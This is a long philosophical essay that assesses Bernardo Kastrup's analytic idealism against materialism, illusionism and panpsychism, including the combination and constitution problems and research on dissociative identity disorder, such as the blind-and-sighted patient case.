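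Kastrup's cosmic consciousness has thoughts that no person has, and these are as unobserved as matter. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) restates the case for idealism on the ground that the physical world "can only be inferred" while consciousness is the given reality. But each person is given only their own consciousness, so idealists have to infer the cosmic one. They can still argue that their view is simpler, because they infer more of a familiar kind of thing while materialists infer a new kind.

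One could also accept Kastrup's account of knowledge and stop there. *Idealist implications of contemporary science* (2023) distinguishes the claim that people know the world only through representations from claims about what lies behind those representations. Some philosophers hold that something lies behind them but that nobody can say anything more about it, not even that it is mental.

### One process under two concepts

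Many materialists accept that there is an explanatory gap but deny that it shows anything about the world. They say the taste a drinker experiences and a certain pattern of neurons firing are a single process that people can think about in two ways. Daniel Stoljar named this reply the phenomenal concept strategy in *Physicalism and phenomenal concepts*. A phenomenal concept is a concept of an experience in terms of what it is like to have it. The strategy's defenders think these concepts differ from all others and that the arguments against materialism fail to account for the difference. Stoljar argues that no version of the strategy succeeds.

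The usual comparison is with water. People knew water long before chemists discovered that it is H₂O, and nobody could have deduced this from the meaning of the word "water". Knowing the chemistry shows why water flows and boils, but knowing the neuroscience doesn't seem to show why coffee tastes bitter. The strategy is meant to account for this difference. A person gets the concept of a taste by tasting, and can apply it by recalling the taste, while a neuroscientist gets the concept of a firing pattern from theories and instruments. Because the sources are so different, no reasoning leads from one concept to the other. Even if the firing and the taste were the same thing, someone could always think that the firing might have occurred without *this* taste.

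Rosenberg appeals to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who learns every physical fact about colour vision inside a black-and-white room but still learns something when she first sees red. Defenders of the phenomenal concept strategy reply that she gains a new way of thinking about a process she already knew about. *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog, 2012) uses this strategy against arguments that reject materialism because of an explanatory gap. Balog also raises the possibility that consciousness is beyond human understanding.

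The reply targets the step from materialism to the claim that the physical facts imply all the others. Materialists can reject this step if "imply" means that a perfect reasoner could deduce the other facts from the physical ones. Rosenberg tries to block the reply by arguing that the physical facts don't necessitate experiences at all, not even in a way that people would have to discover, as they discovered the nature of water. But his reason is that a taste, as we know it, is not a pattern of differences, and a materialist will say that he is comparing two concepts rather than two things.

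Kastrup replies that identifying experience with a brain process merely redefines a word. In *No ghost, just a shell*, Kastrup (2020) asks why one shouldn't equally say that consciousness is the twitching of his left big toe. He argues that physicists could redefine gravity as the curvature of spacetime because nobody is directly acquainted with gravity, whereas everyone is acquainted with experience. The toe comparison is unfair, because his brain activity varies with what he sees and tastes, while his toe's twitches don't. But identity is symmetric, so if a taste and the neural firing are the same thing, it remains open whether neuroscience or the experience of tasting reveals more of its nature.

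Some materialists would say that the taste is the inner nature of the firing. Rosenberg replies that a property of a physical thing need not be a physical property, just as not every property of a living thing is biological. He thinks a materialist who accepts such hidden natures has adopted a view on which nature has both physical and experiential aspects.

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, offers a more general objection, often called the master argument. It uses zombies, creatures physically identical to humans but without experience, to test whether phenomenal concepts, or whatever special feature of our thinking the strategy relies on, can explain the gap. If we can conceive of zombies lacking that feature, then the physical facts don't explain it, and there is a new gap. If we can't, then zombies have the feature but still don't know what coffee tastes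 like, so the feature can't explain how we know.

Sasaki (2025), in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy and the Master Argument*, proposes to answer the master argument by combining the strategy with illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist. Zombies then cause no trouble, because we have no further knowledge that they lack. This means giving up real experienced qualities, which materialists such as Balog wanted to keep. François Kammerer, in *Conscious Experiences as Ultimate Seemings*, raises a different worry, that most versions of the strategy make phenomenal concepts too unlike the rest of human thought to be credible.

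### Whether experience is an illusion

Illusionists set aside the problem of how phenomenal consciousness arises and ask why it seems to exist, as Keith Frankish does in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*. In *The demystification of consciousness*, an essay for the website of the Institute of Art and Ideas, he says that people are obviously conscious in a straightforward sense, and that illusionists reject only "a certain conception of what consciousness is".

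On his account, tasting coffee is receiving rich information about it that affects behaviour, memory, emotion and belief. When people look inward, they misrepresent this complicated process as a simple, private quality. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) contrasts this with the Churchlands' view that the relevant mental states do not exist.

Kastrup thinks that illusionism refutes itself. He argues that an illusion is something a person experiences, so if coffee seems to the drinker to have a bitter quality, that seeming is already an experience with a quality of its own, whether or not it is accurate. Frankish replies that this assumes the point in dispute, that experience consists in awareness of mental qualities. In his view, being under the illusion of having such qualities means being inclined to believe in them and to react as if they were there.

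Frankish and Kastrup use "seem" in different senses. A false theorem can seem true to a mathematician, and this need be no more than a strong inclination to believe it. A stick half in water seems bent in a way that involves how it looks. Frankish needs the seeming of qualities to be like the first case, while Kastrup assumes it is like the second. Frankish is therefore right that the objection is not a proof. But it is very hard to believe that a toothache is only an inclination to think that something hurts, together with its effects, and this is probably why most people reject illusionism, rather than because of the logic of illusions.

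Kastrup also accuses Frankish of confusing consciousness with metaconsciousness. He argues that people experience their breathing without attending to it, so misrepresentation during introspection can't be what makes something an experience. This objection is weaker because Frankish writes that people are aware of their experiences "or can easily become" so, and his account of tasting requires information with wide effects, which can occur without introspection. Frankish needs introspection only to explain why people believe in private qualities.

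As a computer engineer, Kastrup admired the designs of Pentti Haikonen, a Nokia researcher who proposed a machine with feedback loops that would represent its own activity to itself. Kastrup accepts that such a machine might spontaneously claim to be conscious, but he denies that the design explains consciousness. He says the human case is different because "we actually know that we are conscious". Accepting that the machine might claim to be conscious helps his opponent, because it would presumably also claim to know this. An illusionist can ask how Kastrup's certainty differs from the machine's, and Kastrup can only point again to the experience itself.

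In *Not Disillusioned*, Frankish (2016) accepts that the intuition that experience has real qualities is powerful, but he recommends distrusting it while researchers try to explain it. Later attempts address the meta-problem, which is why people think there is a hard problem at all. Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson argued in 2019 that people infer a mysterious realm of qualities and report an explanatory gap, although the qualities are only variables in a model and not raw data. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) proposes that people expect that others, and they themselves, could understand them perfectly, and that this excessive expectation makes the hard problem persist.

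A successful explanation of this kind would weaken any argument that starts from how mysterious consciousness seems. If people would find consciousness mysterious for social reasons anyway, their puzzlement is poor evidence of a gap in nature. The explanation would not settle the matter, since people might have real experiences and also a social tendency to find them puzzling. Kastrup could accept all of it, because he thinks a brain mechanism is how mental activity looks from outside.

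James Tartaglia, in *What is at Stake in Illusionism?*, agrees with Frankish that if materialism is true then phenomenal consciousness must be an illusion, and thinks no position in between is tenable. But he rejects materialism, partly because the materialist kind of illusionism undermines the basis on which people formed their picture of the physical world. This resembles Kastrup's point that matter is an inference from experience. An illusionist can reply that science needs observers who take in reliable information, but that this information needn't come with private qualities.

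### What taking consciousness as basic explains

Kastrup avoids the hard problem by making consciousness the one basic thing, which, he says, "does not need to be reduced". But no theory needs to reduce what it takes as basic. Materialists, for example, don't explain why charge exists, and this isn't considered a flaw in physics.

Physicists have made progress by adding to the list of basic things. In the nineteenth century, James Clerk Maxwell pictured electromagnetic effects in terms of gears and pulleys. Later physicists dropped the machinery and treated the field as basic. They had equations that gave the field's strength and direction and predicted radio waves before anyone had produced them. Treating the field as basic left its existence unexplained, but it let physicists explain many other things.

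Kastrup has no such equations for experience, and the idea of an excitation of consciousness doesn't explain why one feels cold rather than warm. He doesn't have to explain how experience could come from something that lacks it, which is an advantage if materialists can't explain it. But he declines to answer why there is experience at all. Shani adds that many philosophers doubt whether idealists can account for causation or space, and that idealists would face a hard problem of matter if they couldn't.

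Other theories share this advantage. *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* (2026) describes two ways of making consciousness fundamental, which are to add phenomenal properties to the physical ones or to give a richer account of what the physical is. Dualists can take the first approach and panpsychists the second. Even if Rosenberg's argument succeeds, it supports their theories as much as Kastrup's.

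## The conceptual argument against panpsychism, and the matching problem for idealism

Rosenberg's argument doesn't count against panpsychism, so Kastrup needs a separate one. He relies on the philosopher Sam Coleman, who argues that small subjects cannot combine into a large one. Analytic idealism has the reverse problem, because Kastrup has to explain how one large subject could divide into small ones.

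### Why panpsychists put experience into matter

Besides Russell's point that physics leaves the inner nature of matter open, panpsychists can appeal to an argument that the astronomer Arthur Eddington made in 1928. A person's own nervous system is the one physical thing they know from within, and from within it seems to consist of experiences. Kastrup thinks this makes the panpsychists' starting idea, that experience may be the inner nature of matter, "eminently reasonable".

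Galen Strawson, a leading defender of panpsychism, adds that experience could not have come from ingredients wholly without it. Molecules that aren't liquid can form a liquid because being liquid means that the molecules slide past one another. Strawson sees no comparable way for particles without experience to produce a taste. Philip Goff (2017), on Oxford University Press's blog, points out that this argument is incomplete until the combination problem is solved. In *Response to Bernardo Kastrup* (2020), a post on his blog, Conscience and Consciousness, he also credits panpsychism with allowing experiences to have effects.

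Chalmers divides the combination problem into three. Panpsychists have to explain how small subjects combine into one subject, such as a person drinking coffee, and how the few basic qualities that particles might have could yield every taste and colour. They also have to explain why the person's experience, with a cup on the left and a voice on the right, is laid out so differently from the neurons in the brain. Coleman's argument is about the first problem, how subjects combine.

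### Blue, red and purple

Panpsychists want to explain human minds in terms of small ones, and they also hold that the small minds belong to subjects. Coleman (2014), in *The Real Combination Problem*, argues that they can't do both. He defines a subject as a point of view with a private field of experience, which other subjects cannot experience directly. He takes his idea of combination from chemistry. When hydrogen and oxygen form water, the atoms alter one another but continue to exist in the molecule. If subjects combine in this way, the small points of view must continue to exist in the large one.

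Suppose that one subject sees only blue, another sees only red, and they combine into a subject that sees purple. The colours might survive in an altered form. But the first subject's point of view was that of seeing only blue, and the second's was that of seeing only red. The new subject has a single point of view, from which it cannot see only blue and also only red. If it saw the two colours side by side instead, it still wouldn't see only blue or only red.

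William Seager, another philosopher sympathetic to panpsychism, suggests that the small subjects stop existing when the large one absorbs them. Coleman replies that they would then have nothing to contribute. Something is a point of view because it excludes what other points of view contain, so a collection of them can't explain a single, unified successor. The large subject would appear without explanation as the small ones vanished, and panpsychists rejected materialism to avoid this kind of unexplained appearance.

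A panpsychist can answer that parts often have properties that the whole lacks. A two-kilogram brick still weighs two kilograms when it is part of a two-tonne wall. Likewise, the blue subject might still see only blue while being part of a larger subject that sees both colours. Coleman can rule this out only if a subject's experiences are private from every other subject, including one that contains it. The panpsychist could say that they are private only from subjects that don't contain it. Kastrup would find it hard to object, because he mentions reports of patients in whom one alter has some access to another's experiences. If he accepts those reports, he accepts that one subject can experience what belongs to another.

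This reply may make combination possible, but it doesn't explain it. If one subject sees blue and another sees red, it doesn't follow that any subject sees both. Goff argued in 2009, in a panpsychist version of the zombie argument, that we can conceive of all the particles in a brain having their experiences without any further subject who is the person. Coleman tried to answer this in *Combination for Panpsychists*, but later concluded that subjects cannot combine.

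Goff and Gregory Miller later proposed that subjects form a larger subject when they stand in a special relation, which they call phenomenal bonding. Siddharth (2021), in *Against Phenomenal Bonding*, argues that this does not answer the objection that subjects cannot combine. Miller has replied that Siddharth misunderstood what the proposal was for. Nobody can yet say what the relation is, except that it bonds subjects, so the proposal does not yet explain how they combine.

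Shani and Williams (2025), in *The incoherence challenge for subject combination*, distinguish two charges against panpsychists: that the small experiences don't imply the large ones, and that the idea of subjects combining is incoherent. They defend the second charge and conclude that building minds out of small subjects is a dead end. The comparison with the brick suggests that this is too strong, unless we accept Coleman's strict account of privacy. But the first charge remains, and no panpsychist has answered it convincingly.

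Coleman recommends giving up the small subjects and keeping the qualities. On this view, blue and red exist at the bottom level with nobody seeing them, and a subject arises when such qualities come together in the right way. This avoids having to combine points of view, but it requires colours and pains that nobody experiences, which many people find as hard to understand as combination.

### The grain of the image

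Kastrup also objects to how panpsychists arrive at the idea of tiny subjects. They observe that bodies consist of particles and infer that minds consist of particle-sized minds. He says this attributes the structure of what people perceive to the perceiver. Physicists know about particles only through experiments whose results they perceive, and particles are the smallest elements into which they can divide those perceptions. He compares particles to the pixels in a television picture of an actor, which make up the picture but not the actor.

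The conclusion is right as far as it goes. Even if consciousness is the inner nature of matter, it need not divide where matter seems to divide. Freya Mathews made this point in 2011 without Kastrup's assumption that bodies are only images. But the comparison with television is weak. A screen has the same pixels whoever appears on it, and they explain nothing about the actor, whereas the molecules in a person's body explain a great deal about that person, including why caffeine keeps them awake.

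Kastrup also believes that some of the structure in the image comes from the person, since he thinks different patterns of brain activity correspond to different experiences. He therefore needs a reason to treat those patterns as information about a mind while treating the division into particles as a product of perception. The reason he suggests in *The universal mind* (Kastrup, 2020) is that people know from the inside that they are conscious as wholes, whereas, as far as he can tell, there is nothing it feels like to be a single neuron in his brain. But a panpsychist would also expect him to find no such feeling, since a neuron's experiences would be private to the neuron, and Kastrup himself holds that his liver corresponds to experiences he can't report.

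Goff (2020), in *A conscious universe*, replies that panpsychists need not start from particles. He thinks that physicists can still interpret their theories in terms of particles, but that panpsychists can also identify the basic forms of consciousness with fields that fill the universe. This leaves only one basic subject, which makes the view a form of cosmopsychism.

### Starting from the universe

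Cosmopsychism has attracted several philosophers in recent years, including Mathews, Itay Shani, Goff, and Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager. Besides finding support in entanglement, the view doesn't require smallest things. If matter divides into ever smaller parts without end, there is no bottom level for tiny subjects to occupy. Wager's *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism* treats avoiding this problem of infinite decomposition as an advantage of cosmopsychism. Chalmers notes a matching worry, which he credits to Einar Bohn, that there might be no largest thing either, only universes inside larger universes.

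Much of analytic idealism comes from Shani, whom Kastrup reads as an idealist too. In Shani's theory, cosmic consciousness has a concealed side, which is its creative activity, and a revealed side, which is how that activity appears to the subjects within it. Kastrup adopts this distinction, with surrounding thoughts as the concealed side and their extrinsic appearance as the revealed side. He also adopts Shani's view that every subject takes from the whole the capacity to have experiences and an implicit sense of being someone to whom things appear. Both hold that subjects differ only because the activity in each part of cosmic consciousness is different.

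Kastrup disagrees with Shani about where the cosmic subject divides. In Shani's account, it first divides into subjects at the level of the smallest particles, which then combine to form people. Shani therefore has to explain both the division and the combination. Kastrup considers the particle stage unnecessary and argues that the cosmic subject divides directly into living organisms. He also finds it hard to believe that an electron has experiences rich enough for it to become absorbed in them, as Shani's account of separation requires.

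Kastrup nevertheless accepts that Shani may have escaped Coleman's argument. Shani claims that small subjects can form larger ones if they already share a ground in cosmic consciousness, and Kastrup says he has no reason to doubt it. His objection to combination in Shani's account is that it is unnecessary, not that it is impossible.

### How one subject could have private parts

If a person drinking coffee and another drinking tea are both parts of one cosmic subject, idealism must explain why the coffee drinker can't taste the tea. It must also explain how the cosmic subject can have the coffee drinker's experience as the drinker has it. The cosmic subject tastes the coffee together with the tea, but the drinker tastes only coffee, so the two can't have the same point of view.

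This is the reverse of Coleman's argument. He starts from one subject that sees only blue and another that sees only red, and concludes that their points of view cannot survive in a larger one. A cosmopsychist starts from a subject that sees everything, and has to explain how its point of view can contain one limited to blue.

Chalmers calls both difficulties the constitution problem, because each concerns how minds on one scale could make up minds on another. He adds an argument modelled on Goff's zombies. It seems conceivable that the cosmic subject could exist, with all its experiences, without any other subjects. If whatever is conceivable in this way is possible, then the existence of the cosmic subject does not guarantee that the two people at the table exist. An opponent of Chalmers's zombie arguments can reject the step from conceivability to possibility, but this is harder for Kastrup,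 who agrees that physical facts could never imply experiences.

Goff defends cosmopsychism in *Cosmopsychism, Micropsychism and the Grounding Relation* by asking what it means for one thing to be "nothing over and above" another. A party is nothing over and above some people revelling, because talk of a party is only a way of talking about them. A person's experience of red is also nothing over and above their whole experience, but for a different reason. Both are real, and the experience of red is one aspect of the whole.

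Panpsychists who start from particles cannot use the model of aspects, because a human mind is not an aspect of an electron's mind. Goff concludes that they must treat human minds like parties. But someone who asks what it is like to be Bill wants to know about Bill, not about the particles in his brain. Cosmopsychists can treat Bill's mind as a real aspect of the universe's mind. Goff allows that there may be a third way for one thing to be "nothing over and above" another, which would reopen the question for panpsychists.

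His own examples fall short of what cosmopsychists need, because an experience of red is an aspect of a subject's experience but not another subject. Chalmers makes this objection, saying that there doesn't seem to be a separate subject who has just his visual experiences. Goff accepts that it is hard to imagine one subject inside another, and suggests that this is because nobody fully understands what a subject is. He proposes that consciousness is one aspect of a larger property, "consciousness+", whose other aspects give subjects their causal powers and their extension in space. If people understood consciousness+, they might see how one subject could contain another.

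This makes the inability to explain the division less embarrassing, but a panpsychist who starts from particles can make the same move, since an unknown aspect of matter might just as well explain how subjects combine. Goff is also "cautiously pessimistic" about anyone ever learning what the other aspects are. Kastrup cannot accept the proposal, because consciousness+ is partly nonmental and he holds that everything is mental, so he has to explain the division with experience alone.

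Wager, whose thesis calls this the derivation problem, has since written *In Defence of Cosmopsychism* (2025), which treats individual minds as deriving from the mind of the universe. Miri Albahari responds to the problem in *Beyond Cosmopsychism and the Great I Am* by grounding the world in a universal consciousness with no division between subject and object. If there is no cosmic point of view, nobody experiences the coffee together with the tea, and there is no larger point of view for the drinker's to fit inside. But it is then unclear how anything came to have a point of view.

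Ramm, in *Panpsychism and the First-Person Perspective*, blames the difficulty on the assumption that consciousness is inside things. If we picture subjects as hidden inside brains or particles, it is hard to see how they could join. Ramm observes that a field of experience does not seem, to the person who has it, to have a frame around it, and thinks that subjects might overlap. But a field of experience could have limits without visible edges, just as people can't see behind their heads even though they see no border where their visual field ends.

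### One subject or many

Chalmers discusses Kastrup's solution as a form of identity cosmopsychism, the view that each person *is* the cosmic subject. This answers the argument from conceivability, because there are no further subjects to explain. But if the coffee drinker and the tea drinker are both identical to the cosmic subject, they are identical to each other, and the coffee drinker is tasting the tea. Kastrup's theory of dissociation would have to explain why both consequences seem plainly false. On this theory, the single subject has all the experiences, but as the coffee drinker it has no access to those it has as the tea drinker.

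Chalmers thinks this is coherent, worth taking seriously, and more promising than anything available to panpsychists who start from particles. But he calls it "massively revisionary" about people's minds and their relations to one another. It would mean that everyone is unaware of nearly all the experiences they are having, and that something like a mental disorder is the normal human condition. It is also unclear what in the universe at large would correspond to the processes that fragment a patient's mind.

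Chalmers compares the missing experiences to a smaller effect that the philosopher Ned Block has discussed. People who see a grid of letters for a fraction of a second often feel that they saw all of them, although they can name only about four. Block concludes that people can experience more than they can access. But these viewers have the impression of having seen the other letters, whereas the coffee drinker has no impression of tasting tea.

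The revision is especially awkward for Kastrup because his argument against illusionists relies on people's certainty about their own experience. He can reply that people may be sure of the experiences they notice without noticing every experience they have. This reply protects the drinker's belief that the coffee tastes bitter, but not the belief "I am not tasting tea". That belief seems about as certain to most people, yet it is false if identity cosmopsychism is true.

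Kastrup may not hold this view consistently. In 2018 he wrote that "different alters are different subjects" and that their formation breaks up an original subject into several. In a 2020 blog essay, *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments*, he says that "there was only one subject all along" and that the many are an illusion. He has to either explain how one subject can produce others or, if all alters are one subject, accept that the coffee drinker tastes the tea.

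On a third reading, alters share one consciousness as waves share one sea, and no point of view takes in both drinks. This fits Kastrup's account of dissociation, in which experiences on either side of a boundary are closed to each other, and it answers both questions about the people at the table. But then cosmic consciousness is not one subject in Coleman's sense, because it has no single point of view. It would be one in the way a physical field is one, and calling it a mind would need further justification.

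### The dispute with Goff

Kastrup and Goff argued over these problems in the summer of 2020, at the online festival HowTheLightGetsIn and then in essays. Kastrup accused Goff of contradicting himself by saying both that the physical world is fundamental and that physical properties are forms of consciousness. If they are forms of consciousness, he argued, only consciousness is fundamental. This charge fails if Goff means that the properties are identical to forms of consciousness, because both terms would then refer to the same fundamental properties.

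The argument about division was more serious. Goff suggested that basic laws of nature might make small subjects combine. Kastrup replied that positing such a law is merely declaring that combination happens. Goff answered that Kastrup had no explanation of dissociation either, so Kastrup's complaint that panpsychists cannot explain combination "seems to me to have no force".

Kastrup thinks the two cases are quite different. Philosophers ask how something could happen in order to judge whether it does. No one has observed matter producing consciousness or subjects combining, so materialists and panpsychists need to explain how these could happen. Psychiatrists, he says, have observed one mind dividing into several, so an explanation of how this happens would be welcome but is not necessary. He offers a partial one, in which some of a mind's contents become isolated from the rest, and suspects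 that a full one will need a better theory of time.

Kastrup is right that we can know that something happens without knowing how. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone could explain it. But he describes what psychiatrists observe as one mind *believing* itself to be many, and says that this illusion is all he needs. The illusion is not enough, because a subject that tasted the coffee and the tea together would have no reason to believe that it was two people. Something must already keep the tastes apart for the illusion to arise, so the privacy has to be real even if there is only one subject.

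Kastrup also asks whether anyone has ever met two people who merged into one mind. Something like this seems to happen when treatment reunites a patient's alters. He answers in a postscript that no subjects combine in such cases because there was only ever one, and that "combination" properly refers to fundamental small subjects forming a larger one. But if there was only ever one subject, no subject divided when the illness began. Coleman's argument also applies to points of view whether or not they are fundamental. If a patient's alters are separate subjects, their reunion at least replaces several points of view with one, and Coleman says the several could never explain the one.

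Goff is therefore right that Kastrup applies a stricter standard to panpsychists than to himself. Kastrup criticises him for making combination a basic law, yet treats the capacity to dissociate as a basic feature of cosmic consciousness. Kastrup could have raised another objection to making the combined subject a new basic thing. Chalmers points out that if the larger subject is something extra, panpsychists have to explain how it can affect a physical world in which every event already has a physical cause, which is the difficulty that led them to reject dualism.

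But Goff did not show that the two positions are equally well supported. Kastrup can point to patients who might be cases of division, whereas Goff can't state even one law of combination. Goff also said in *A conscious universe* that he was again developing a cosmopsychist view, so he needs his own account of how a universal subject contains smaller ones. In a conversation for UnHerd (McGilchrist and Goff, 2025), Goff framed panpsychism in terms of particles for the sake of argument and said that human consciousness is "somehow built up" from simpler forms. How this happens is still unexplained, as it was in 2017.

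Kastrup's advantage depends on whether a patient's alters really are separate subjects. If they are, he has an example of one subject dividing into several, but panpsychists can claim the patient's recovery as the closest thing yet found to an example of several subjects combining into one.

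## Clinical reports of dissociation

Kastrup cites dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, as evidence that one mind can become several subjects. A person with this diagnosis has two or more distinct identities, or alters, that take control at different times. Alters may differ in name, age, sex and voice, and patients often report that one can't remember what another did. The American diagnostic manual still requires such amnesia, but the World Health Organization's current manual does not (Roepke, Priebe and colleagues, 2026, *Dissociative Identity Disorder and Partial Dissociative Identity Disorder*).

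Milder dissociation would not serve Kastrup's purpose. In *There Is an ‘Unconscious,’ but It May Well Be Conscious*, he mentions a man who, after an accident, could accurately report his memories but no longer felt that they were his. Kastrup needs a case closer to that of the coffee drinker and the tea drinker, who have different experiences at the same moment, each hidden from the other.

Kastrup's argument depends on three claims. The patients' reports must reflect distinct states of mind, these states must belong to separate subjects who are conscious at the same time, and what happens in a person with one brain must be a guide to what could happen in a universal mind without a brain.

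### A patient with blind and sighted states

*Blind und sehend in einer Person* (Waldvogel, Ullrich and Strasburger, 2007) describes a woman who came to psychotherapy at 33 with a guide dog. She had gradually gone blind after a head injury 13 years earlier. Eye specialists found her eyes intact and attributed the blindness to her visual cortex. In therapy she showed more than ten identities, some of whom spoke only English and some only German.

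In the fourth year of treatment, a teenage male identity suddenly recognised words on a magazine cover. His sight soon returned fully, and the therapist used hypnotic techniques to extend it to other identities. For several months, some identities could see while others remained blind, and the patient could switch between them within seconds.

During these months, the researchers recorded visual evoked potentials, electrical responses in the brain that normally occur about a tenth of a second after a visual pattern changes. The patient looked at a checkerboard whose black and white squares swapped places once or ten times a second. In a sighted state, she produced a clear response after 104 to 106 milliseconds. When the researchers called up a blind identity by name, they found no reproducible response, whether the squares were large or small. They tested her in the order sighted, blind,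 sighted to rule out tiredness, and an observer checked that her eyes stayed open and on the screen.

Kastrup cites a later account, Strasburger and Waldvogel's *Sight and blindness in the same person* (2015). Brain scans of the same patient support this account. In *Suppression of afferent visual information in a patient with dissociative identity disorder* (2010), Strasburger, Waldvogel and colleagues found that the primary visual cortex and the thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, showed no activity during the blind state but were normally active during the sighted one.

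The patient could have blurred her vision without the observer noticing. Waldvogel and colleagues reply that blurring should have affected small squares more than large ones, but they don't rule it out. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Multiple Personalities, Blindness and the Brain*, finds the result remarkable but wants further tests. The patient is also unusual. *A Unique Case of Psychogenic Blindness and Multiple Personality* (The NESS, 2026) reports that a 2001 study found normal responses in all 72 people it examined with psychologically caused blindness. Her blindness was also incomplete. When the eye specialists examined her, flashes of light produced normal responses, and a test with a rotating striped drum found weak but measurable vision.

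If the result holds, the brain's response to visual input can change greatly when an identity reports being blind. Kastrup concludes that dissociation has a "literally blinding power" and so could explain why people can't read each other's thoughts. But when people can't read each other's thoughts, the hidden experience still exists: the tea drinker is having an experience that the coffee drinker can't access. In the patient's blind state, her visual cortex did not respond to the checkerboard, and Kastrup holds that brain activity is what experience looks like from outside. So on his account, it seems nobody was seeing the checkerboard, not even a sighted alter in the background. The case is evidence that a change of identity can stop an experience, which is different from hiding one that continues.

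### Patients and actors in the scanner

Schlumpf, Reinders and colleagues (2014), in *Dissociative Part-Dependent Resting-State Activity in Dissociative Identity Disorder*, tested whether people could reproduce such differences by pretending. They recruited 15 women with the disorder and 15 female actors. The actors learned about the disorder and practised two identities, an "apparently normal part" that avoids traumatic memories and an "emotional part" that relives them. The researchers measured blood flow in each woman's brain while she lay in a scanner with her eyes closed for five minutes in each identity. They had usable scans from 11 patients and 12 actors.

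The patients had more blood flow in areas that deal with bodily sensation, movement and thinking about oneself when they were in the emotional part, and more in the thalamus when they were in the apparently normal part. The actors' blood flow also differed between their two identities, but mostly in other areas, including some involved in visual imagery and empathy. Schlumpf and colleagues concluded that role-playing does not explain the disorder.

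The data do not fully support that conclusion. The researchers corrected for the number of comparisons but not for the many thousands of points in the brain they tested, so some differences may be due to chance. One of the patients' main effects, higher blood flow in the thalamus, also appeared in the actors. Everyone played the apparently normal part first, and most of the patients were taking medication. The patients had spent years in therapy and could switch on request, so they may not be typical.

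More importantly, an actor in a scanner has to work at playing a role, while a patient who believes in her identities doesn't. Their scans could therefore differ even if the patient's identities came entirely from suggestion, since proponents of that explanation don't claim that patients are acting.

Other studies have the same difficulty. *Fact or Factitious?* (Reinders et al., 2012) compared 11 patients with 18 people imitating the disorder, 10 of them highly prone to fantasy, and neither the fantasy-prone imitators nor the others matched the patients' reactions to accounts of trauma. *Overt and covert processing of self-relevance information in dissociative identity disorder* (Strouza, Lawrence et al., 2025) compared the responses of 14 patients, 14 actors, 14 people with post-traumatic stress disorder and 14 healthy people to personally chosen words. The patients responded more slowly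 than the actors and the other controls, which Strouza and colleagues take as further support for the authenticity of the disorder. These results make it unlikely that the patients were faking, but a sincere patient may still be one subject who believes that she is several.

### Trauma or suggestion

Psychiatrists and psychologists disagree about where the identities come from. According to the trauma model, a child who suffers severe and repeated abuse copes by keeping the memories apart from everyday life, and the separated parts develop into identities. According to the sociocognitive model, distressed people come to interpret their changing moods and conflicting impulses as different identities. They learn to do this from films, books, websites and therapists who ask leading questions.

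Both the trauma account of dissociative identity disorder and the sociocognitive model can cite associations as evidence. *Clinical, cognitive, creativity and cultural measures in dissociative identity disorder* reports more traumatic experiences among patients than among controls and counts this in favour of the trauma account. But Bachrach and Huntjens (2025), in *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID*, explain that newer versions of the sociocognitive model also allow for childhood trauma, without making it the direct cause. Supporters of the sociocognitive model can point to evidence that some therapists hold beliefs that could encourage suggestion. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* reports belief in repressed memories among trauma therapists and warns that attempts to recover such memories can create false ones.

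Roepke and colleagues reviewed the research on dissociative identity disorder and concluded that the diagnosis is "insufficiently validated". They found few studies, many of which reuse the same small groups of patients. Surveys suggest that about 1.3 per cent of people have the disorder, which would be more than a million people in Germany, yet German psychiatric and psychosomatic hospitals recorded it as the main diagnosis only 381 times in 2023. Roepke and colleagues advise therapists not to attribute symptoms to different identities, because this may produce the disorder.

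Their strongest evidence concerns memory. A patient who learns something in one identity and is tested in another often says she doesn't know it, but most experiments have found that she does. *Inter-Identity Autobiographical Amnesia in Patients with Dissociative Identity Disorder* (Huntjens, Verschuere and McNally, 2012) tested 11 patients, 27 ordinary controls and 23 people simulating the disorder, using a task designed to detect knowledge that people don't admit to having. Bachrach and Huntjens reviewed about twenty years of such experiments and report that knowledge passes between identities, including personal and trauma-related memories. They suggest that patients' memory works normally but that patients avoid retrieving some memories, for example because they fear losing control.

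Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, found partial amnesia between identities. Patients and simulators imagined themselves in one story while in one identity and in a second story while in another. In the study's corrected table of November 2026, 12 patients recognised 67 per cent of the details from the story belonging to the identity being tested and 35 per cent from the other identity's story. Fourteen simulators recognised only 1 per cent of the details from the other identity's story, while people who had simply read both stories recognised 88 per cent. The patients' results varied widely, so the amnesia may be much stronger in some than in others.

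The simulators apparently thought that a person with the disorder would remember nothing, but the patients did not behave that way. This counts against faking, but also against the complete separation between alters that Kastrup needs. In his graph model, no chain of associations leads from one alter's experiences to another's. He could reply that the recognised details had merely influenced the second identity. The patients more often found details from the other story familiar than remembered reading them, which gives this reply some support. But an influence that lets someone pick out the details of a story is hard to tell apart from access to the story.

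Kastrup doesn't need the trauma account to be true, because suggestion might also produce real changes. Waldvogel and colleagues cite a 1985 experiment in which hypnosis weakened people's brain responses to what they saw. So brain differences between identities can't settle which account is right. The case for separate states would be stronger if independent researchers confirmed these differences in more patients and did not find them in people with borderline personality disorder, whose moods and sense of self also shift sharply. It would be weaker if hypnotised volunteers who sincerely believed they had two identities showed the same differences.

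### Whether alters are conscious at the same time

Separate states don't necessarily belong to separate subjects. Someone who is calm at work and frightened at home is one person in two moods, and a patient might be one person whose memory and sense of self change more drastically. The scanner studies can't rule this out because they recorded the identities one after another. Schlumpf and colleagues even repeated three scans because patients had switched identity or reported that an unintended one was also active.

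Kastrup relies on older reports as evidence that alters can be conscious simultaneously. The American neurologist Morton Prince studied a patient known as Miss Beauchamp in the early twentieth century. According to a summary by Edward Kelly and colleagues that Kastrup quotes, one of her alters "did not become dormant, but persisted and was active" while another dealt with the world. Kastrup also cites the philosopher Stephen Braude, who describes alters as distinct centres of self-awareness. Braude argues that they struggle for control of the body and intentionally interfere in one another's lives, sometimes just to make mischief.

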